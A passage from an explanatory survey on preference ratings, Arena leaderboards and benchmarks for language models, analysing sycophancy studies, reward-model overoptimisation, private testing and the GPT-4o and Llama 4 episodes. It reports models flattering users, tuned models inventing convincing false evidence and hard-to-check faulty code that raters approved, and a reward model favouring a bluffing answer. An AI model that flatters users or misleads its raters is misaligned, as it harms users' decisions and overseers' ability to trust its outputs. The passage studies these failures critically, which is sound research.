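| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The claim that it is weak is well supported, since the most common result in all three datasets was that both answers agreed equally. The claim about where it is concentrated fits Anthropic's data better than Arena's, where the preference was strongest for invalid claims about morals and relationships. That Arena figure may rest on as few as 100 comparisons, the minimum the researchers required, but even then the margin of error would be about 13 points and the figure would stay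 well above zero.

So the old result is too broad. Arena's voters seem to reward flattery when they have behaved badly or misjudged someone, but people don't generally reward it.

Raters may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The habit of dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent before post-training but present in every version after it. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so some of the habit may come from imitating example answers.

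### Flattering advice

Advice about a quarrel has no answer key, but researchers can measure what people intend to do after receiving it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

They first showed that the problem is common by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

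In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that didn't. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales.

The flattered group rated themselves about a point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the flattering one.

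The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to the participants' judgements, so the result came from what the advice said. Participants rated the adviser lower when told it was an AI than when told it was human, but its advice influenced them just as much. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

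These findings have limits. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The chatbots either approved or disapproved, with no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for conflicts resembling ones in which most people would blame the participant, but nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

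Another experiment suggests why people choose such advisers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

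When asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, these users chose on grounds other than usefulness, so their choices don't show that they misjudged it. A vote between two answers doesn't record the voter's reasons. People also say they want something different from what they pick. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI.

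### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning can make people approve of more answers without making more of them correct. In one task, the model read a story or article of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Paid readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the text in front of them. In the other task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

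The researchers tried two reward models for reading, one trained on Arena votes and one on people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students tended to write only two or three simple tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
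|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The tuned reading model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The untuned one sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which readers noticed. The tuned coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

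Later researchers found serious problems in the code behind the experiment. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training software cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the texts at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding convincing. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

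The critics repeated the reading experiment with a newer Llama model, the full texts and a reward model trained on general preferences. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the texts again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is a fair description of raters, but their original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and hadn't mentioned that most questions were unanswerable.

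The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, and their objections don't affect it much. Although the readers had the text and were paid more for correct judgements, they approved about two-thirds of the tuned models' wrong answers, which is still good evidence of what people miss in three minutes. The claim that normal preference tuning teaches models to exploit these mistakes is now much weaker, at least for tasks where the model has the information it needs.

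### Whose preference counts

Most of these studies used crowd workers, who judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Kim and Seo cite earlier research in which crowd workers chose answers for surface properties such as conciseness, while experts paid more attention to factual accuracy and completeness.

The user knows best what the request was for, but also has a personal interest in the reply. This might explain why the preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims was so much stronger on Arena, where voters judge answers to their own messages, than in Anthropic's data, where paid workers played the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task's setup may lead annotators in Community Alignment to take a more value-conscious view. The datasets also differ in topics and models, so this is a guess.

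Averaging creates a separate problem. Suppose 60% of users prefer model A's detailed answers to model B's short ones nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer B just as strongly. A's overall win rate is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A leads by about 382 Elo points among the majority and trails by about 382 among the minority. A leaderboard combines the two groups and shows only a small lead for A, of about 56 points.

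Real users' tastes may vary a lot. In 2026, researchers ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. With the Bradley-Terry method, the average correlation was only 0.04, and for 57% of users it was near zero or negative. With the Elo method, which updates scores one vote at a time, the average was 0.43.

Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap between them is a reason for caution. A ranking based on one person's votes is noisy. Someone who votes 50 times among 40 models sees each model two or three times on average, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives infinite strength to a model that has never lost. Such rankings would match the overall one poorly even if everybody had identical tastes. The topics and writing style of a user's prompts helped predict which models that user preferred, so some of the variation in taste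 is real, but 0.04 almost certainly exaggerates it.

The research company Prolific tries to address part of this by choosing its raters. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard whose participants represent 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain. They compare models in conversations about their own needs and judge several qualities separately, including trust and communication style. Recruiting by demographic group corrects for Arena's self-selected voters and lets a developer see whether older and younger people disagree, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the groups make.

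These ratings record how people feel as they read an answer or shortly afterwards, and a later judgement may differ. Someone who liked a model's advice not to apologise might want to lower their rating after losing a friend, but leaderboards don't collect later ratings. Immediate approval can also mislead developers, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Even after finishing a task, people can misjudge how much a model helped. Some programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

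### Experts, time and sources

Defenders of preference ratings can reply that these studies mostly tested hurried people without expertise or references. Many of the studies' "correct" answers also came from human judgement. Three to five people with no time limit decided the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions. Hosking and colleagues checked carefully and found the errors their crowd workers had missed. In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians identified the weak answers that lay readers accepted.

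Access to sources also seems to help both human and automatic raters. When Berkeley graduate students rechecked Arena votes with a search engine, they favoured the stronger model by a wider margin than the original voters had. In the critics' version of the reading experiment, a reward model trained on general preferences could reward correct answers only when it was given the text. However, none of these studies tested the effect directly by having the same people rate the same answers with and without more time or sources.

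Raters with relevant expertise can still misjudge answers if they don't check them enough. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task knew Python, had ten minutes and could run the code, yet they misjudged 46% of the tuned model's programs. They wrote a handful of simple tests, while the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem. Rating work like this carefully means testing it much as a benchmark does.

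Careful rating is also slow. At the graduate students' pace of about four minutes per comparison, Arena's 82 million votes would take about 5.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,700 people. A developer could instead reserve experts for medicine, law and other fields where mistakes can have serious consequences, and use ordinary votes for film recommendations.

None of this helps much with flattery. When someone asks whether to apologise to a friend, there is no document to check, and the user knows more about the friendship than any expert. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The strangers on Reddit, who had only one side of the story but no stake in it, judged such conflicts differently.

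## What happens when models are trained and selected to win ratings

Ratings can be a good guide to usefulness until developers start trying to raise them. Suppose people with computer trouble get help from many models, and the answers they rate highly are also the ones that most often fix the fault. Ratings would then be a sensible way to choose among those models. But if a developer trains a new model to get high ratings, the training will strengthen any habit that raises ratings, whether or not it helps fix the computer. The link between ratings and repairs was observed in models that were not trained this way, so it may not hold for the new one.

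*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) links such failures to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The reward models that learned to favour long answers are one example.

Developers can aim for high ratings by training a model on ratings, or by making several versions and releasing the one that scores best.

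### Where more training lowers quality

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far training can go before quality falls. Human raters would have had to make a huge number of comparisons, so the researchers replaced them with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then tuned a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score its answers during training.

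The smaller reward model's scores kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Quality is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, and the starting model scores 0.

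The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, which means

log d = α/β − 1

The table shows this calculation for two invented reward models. Both have α = 1, but the second is more robust and has a lower β.

| Divergence (d²) | d | True quality, β = 0.5 | True quality, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
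| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 148.4 | 12.18 | −3.05 | 0.00 |

With the first reward model, quality peaks at a divergence of 7.4. At 54.6 the model is no better than it was before training, and beyond that it is worse. The second reward model allows more training and gives a higher peak. In the experiment, larger reward models had lower values of β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing.

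Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence did not improve the trade-off. The penalty worked much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from tuning than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Picking answers with high scores then means picking lucky errors as well as good answers. An answer that scores s points above average has an expected true quality above average of

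s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If scoring errors vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better than average. But this kind of error can't make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data.

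Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

The gold model stands in for human raters, so these curves show how far a developer can train before raters would like the answers less. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between what raters choose and what they really want. If raters miss factual errors or enjoy flattery, usefulness could start to fall while their ratings are still rising.

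### How far it is safe to go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, took 1,000 prompts from Arena, and collected 600 answers to each. This gave them up to 300,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models. The gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to

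√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Raising K helps only until it reaches about log M, and going further risks overoptimisation.

Extra ratings add little because logarithms grow slowly. If we ignore the constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6 and the largest achievable gain by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of retraining it, so the exact rule may differ for reinforcement learning.

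In practice, a developer has no gold model to show when to stop tuning. As a substitute, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They tuned a language model against the first reward model and used the second only to check its answers. The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors peculiar to the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

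The check can't catch errors that both halves share, and both came from the same pool of crowd workers. Bai and colleagues' reward models made at least one serious error. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing the answer and suggested Googling it. The other claimed to have done a Google search and said there were 270 electors in all (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win). The reward models scored the second reply much higher. They may have done so badly because they had learned only from text written by language models, not by people. But reinforcement learning tends to find such weaknesses, because a model that happens to bluff gets rewarded for it.

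Bai and colleagues' remedy was to collect new ratings about once a week on answers from their latest models, and to retrain the reward model on old and new ratings together. Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting chatbots. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their own curve. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, quality rises by an extra

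β · d · log k

For the first reward model in the table, one long run to a divergence of 54.6 gains nothing, while two runs to half that divergence would gain about 2.6. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Fresh ratings also correct only the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, so they won't help if the raters themselves prefer a confident bluff.

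### Choosing the luckiest version

A developer can also raise a score without any training, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, the published score will be 1210 three times in four and 1190 otherwise, for an average of 1205. With ten copies, it will be 1210 in all but one case in 1,024.

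Errors in Arena scores are closer to a bell curve, and they shrink as votes accumulate. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error is about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If ten identical copies of a model are rated, the highest score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high. The table gives this expected inflation in Elo points.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
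|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that some large developers could do this. Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10 private versions between January and March. Arena published scores only for models that developers released. Cohere has an interest in the matter because it competes on the leaderboard.

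The paper's simulation suggests a much larger advantage than the table above shows, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. Its summary puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while its main text puts it at about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both be right for one simulation, because testing 20 versions must do at least as well as testing 10.

Cohere also ran a live test, submitting two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena that they were the same. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is only just larger than chance would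 explain.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena, which operates Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. Its analysis puts the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It adds that the inflation disappears as new votes come in after release, because the luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones.

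Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains why the paper's simulation gives larger numbers. The simulated versions differed in true quality as well as in luck, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. The organisers argue that this part is not a problem, because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

They seem to be right about luck. A bonus of 10 or 20 points matters when reporting which model is in first place, but it is small compared with the difference between a strong model and a weak one, and new votes remove it. Their second argument works only if the version that wins votes is also the most useful. Suppose two of the 27 versions are equally accurate and one is chattier. If voters prefer chattier answers, new votes will confirm its lead. Gao and colleagues found that picking the best of many answers leads to overoptimisation,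 just as reinforcement learning does, and picking the best of many models could do the same.

An earlier reply from Arena disappointed the programmer and blogger Simon Willison for a related reason. He objected that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer, which encourages them to game the system and hides how well their models usually do.

Arena has since changed some rules. In September 2025, it began marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who want a leaderboard score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

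*The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena go further by publishing every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and capping private testing at, for example, three versions at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test multiple versions before release "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated limit, and gives them the results privately. So the new rules deal with luck and with swapped models, but a developer can still search for the version that voters like best.

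### Practising on Arena's prompts

Private tests also give developers data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Recent prompts are valuable because visitors repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

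To see how much the data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, keeping the amount of training fixed and changing only the share of examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
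|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 204 Elo points on this test, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and may come from overfitting, which means learning the quirks of one test instead of a general skill.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. The version with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points and did better than the version with 30%, so the loss didn't grow with the amount of data. MMLU also tests knowledge, which fine-tuning on chat prompts probably wouldn't add, so a model could become much better at answering real requests while its MMLU score stayed flat. InstructGPT, after all, beat models trained on academic tasks partly because OpenAI had trained it on requests like its customers' own. Telling the two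 explanations apart would have required a third test, with real requests from people who don't use Arena.

LMArena also objects that ArenaHard differs from Arena because its prompts are fixed and no people vote. This is a fair reason to be unsure how large the effect would be on Arena. A language model judge may reward a style that human voters would care less about, and the experiment didn't measure how far the three versions would have moved on the real leaderboard.

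### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it boasted in the launch announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard (quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*). That put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the model people could download was a different version.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests and adding the released version to the site. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). About a week after the launch, the released version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

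In Meta's defence, Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. Meta said it tries out all kinds of versions. The fall of 30 places was also less dramatic than it sounds, because, according to The Decoder, neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can move a model far up the ranking by tuning it for votes. It is weaker evidence that the tuning made the model less useful, because nobody compared how well the two versions helped people do actual work. Anyone who chose Maverick for its score was still misled, because voters liked the version they got less than the one advertised.

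### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

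OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. Results on its automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The small number of users who were given the new version also seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it.

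A few experts on OpenAI's staff who had spent time talking to the new version warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the new version because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

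The update made several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of these ratings.

If that account is right, the trial with users was a poor check on the training, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will get them in a trial too. Bai and colleagues' split-data test has the same weakness when both reward models share an error. OpenAI's automatic tests were independent of the ratings, but they didn't measure the behaviour that had changed.

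User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it noticed GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The number of users may have helped reveal it, or the extra time may have, since flattery that pleases people at first can start to annoy them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block future launches if expert judgement weighed against them, even when the metrics look good.

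### Near-ties at the top

Developers care about first place, and very few votes can decide it. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work by researchers at MIT and IBM, who looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing only two changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

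The Bradley-Terry method gives extra weight to surprising results. Each contest changes a model's strength according to the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus its predicted chance of winning. A loss to an equal opponent counts as −0.5, but a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time counts as −0.95. Even so, removing two such losses from a model with 2,000 votes would raise its score by only about one Elo point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have had almost the same score.

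The finding is therefore a good reason to ignore tiny gaps at the top, but not to distrust the whole ranking. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, and deleting two at random would almost never matter. Removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed which basketball team came first in historical NBA data. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's image leaderboard and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert raters. The researchers credit MT-bench's careful design for the larger share of votes needed.

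Since September 2025, Arena has tried to remove careless votes by excluding users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of contest that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added terms to its formula to correct for both biases.

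Arena also has more at stake commercially than it did as a university project. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and by June its evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year. The obvious customers for them are the companies Arena ranks. Arena also decides how many private versions those companies may test and which conversations it shares with them. This doesn't mean that Arena adjusts scores for paying customers. It has published its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but they can't check the private results, where a conflict of interest would be hardest to see.

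### Benchmarks as targets

Developers game benchmarks too. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama 4, later told the *Financial Times* that the model's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A table made this way can show scores that no single model achieves across all the benchmarks.

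Picking the luckiest result also inflates benchmark scores, and it works better on a short test than on Arena. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of AIME's 30 problems. The best of ten runs will average about 14 percentage points above the model's true level. On a test with 12,000 questions, the gain is less than one point. A developer can also run a benchmark ten times privately and cheaply, whereas testing ten versions on Arena takes thousands of votes and the organisers know about it.

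Benchmarks are easier to repair than ratings, though. If questions leak, researchers can write new ones, and anyone can run a public test on a released model to check the advertised score. After the Maverick episode, Arena had to collect new votes before anyone knew how the released version ranked. Arena's steady supply of new prompts makes memorising answers harder, but it doesn't help when most voters share a weakness, such as a liking for flattery.

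Automatic measures can also reward the wrong behavior because of how they are designed. The "steerability" score on Arena's leaderboard for agents originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. A model that got everything right the first time earned no credit, so a developer could have raised the score by training a model to make easy mistakes and then correct them. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every reply that can be judged. Two weeks later, it fixed a similar flaw in a score for recovering from failed commands.

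## Which measures predict results with real users

Some researchers argue that ratings and benchmarks are both stand-ins for what people achieve with a model, so neither should be trusted without checking it against real results. Reiter (2023), in *We should evaluate real-world impact!*, proposes measuring how a deployed system affects its users, instead of calculating scores on test sets or asking people whether they like its output.

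*More on evaluating impact* (Reiter, 2025) describes an app that warns drivers about habits such as speeding. A rater could judge whether its messages are clear, and a program could check them against the GPS data. The researchers instead gave the app to six drivers for a month and looked for a change in how often they drove unsafely. The result was inconclusive, probably because six drivers were too few.

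Medicine also uses stand-ins. Doctors judge a new blood-pressure drug partly by its effect on blood pressure, because earlier trials found that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Few researchers have done equivalent work for language models. Reiter found that only 0.1% of papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, measured real-world impact. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) covered 125 papers on evaluation, only four of which measured such impact. People at several companies told Reiter that they run such studies but can't publish them. He still wants researchers to use benchmarks, but alongside user studies and trials.

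Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define a system's utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Results with real users can be measured in several ways, such as by the quality of their decisions or how much they remember, and the right baseline depends on the question. Suppose a programmer fixes 10 bugs a week without AI. After six months with an AI assistant, the programmer fixes 14 a week with it but only 9 without it. The assistant now adds 5 bugs a week to the programmer's output, but the number the programmer can fix alone has fallen by 1. A rating at the end of a working day might reflect the help, but probably not the lost skill. A benchmark would reflect neither, because no programmer takes part.

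*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that generic preference scores miss how people express their needs in practice. Mondal and Bhardwaj similarly include win rates among the measures that people treat as signs of usefulness without checking. As evidence, they collected 28 examples of systems that tested well and then disappointed. In one, hospital software for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal tests. But they were looking for failures, and some of the systems, including the sepsis software, aren't language models. The examples show that a good score can mislead, but not how often. Finding that out would take studies that compare several models' scores and ratings with what their users achieve.

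### Programmers with seven models

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for programming in *The RealHumanEval*. They built an online code editor and recruited 243 people, most of them computer science students. A control group of 39 worked without AI, and each of the others used one of seven models. Three suggested code as the person typed (autocomplete), and four answered questions in a chat window. The seven were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of CodeLlama, Meta's open coding model.

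Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could from a set drawn from a pool of 17. A task counted as complete only if its code passed hidden tests. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, to match real work, where an assistant has no direct access to what the programmer intends. People without AI took about 400 seconds per task. The table lists the model families from lowest to highest benchmark score.

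| Model family | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds faster | not applicable |

For the first three families, users worked faster with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but the gains shrank. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version on HumanEval, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, and the margin of error includes no gain. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. This may be because a better model can't do much to reduce the time people spend explaining the task and checking the reply.

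Most of the algorithmic tasks in the study came from HumanEval, and people with AI took 11.4% longer on them than people without it. AI saved time on reshaping data (26.3%) and editing existing code (17.1%). Yet higher HumanEval scores were associated with faster work overall. The differences between task types are only suggestive, but they fit the argument that a narrow test can predict performance on other kinds of work.

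The models rank in a different order by programmers' preferences. Programmers accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least often, copied code from its chat replies least often and rated it least helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for the smaller CodeLlama. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-3.5 ranks first on both acceptance and speed, so the two rankings differ only in the order of the CodeLlama models. A gap like the one between 5% and 9% would arise by chance about one time in five.

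Acceptance is also a weak form of preference. Arena's voters compare two complete answers, whereas a programmer sees one suggestion and presses a key to accept it, often just to see it properly formatted before deleting it. Mozannar and colleagues checked which accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order for programmers' speed, so retention was a better guide than initial acceptance.

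Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger CodeLlama. In 54% of responses about its autocomplete, they complained that it lacked context, compared with about 30% for the other two models. Its chat version also took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller CodeLlama or GPT-3.5. This delay annoyed people, although it didn't measurably slow their work.

The comparison of chat with autocomplete showed a clearer gap between ratings and results. Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful, although they worked at about the same speed with either. Tuning may explain the higher ratings, since the chat models had been tuned to hold conversations and the autocomplete models hadn't. But people may simply have preferred the chat window as a tool, so the result doesn't establish that tuning raises ratings without raising productivity.

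No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, and GPT-3.5's was the only time saving that was statistically significant. The main reason is the small groups, of about 30 people per model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d seconds between two models at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

people per model, where s is the standard deviation of their times. Here s was 153 seconds. With 30 people per model, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 110 seconds, more than a quarter of the time people took without AI. Detecting a difference of 20 seconds would take about 920 people per model. At the $15 that each participant received, comparing two models would cost about $27,500 in payments alone, and the tasks would still be short exercises. Developers who release several models a year have an obvious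 reason to use cheaper measures.

### Quizzes, crosswords and conversation

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001. It also tested a smaller tuned model, text-babbage-001, and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo. Its method, HALIE, evaluates the whole exchange between a person and a model as well as the final output.

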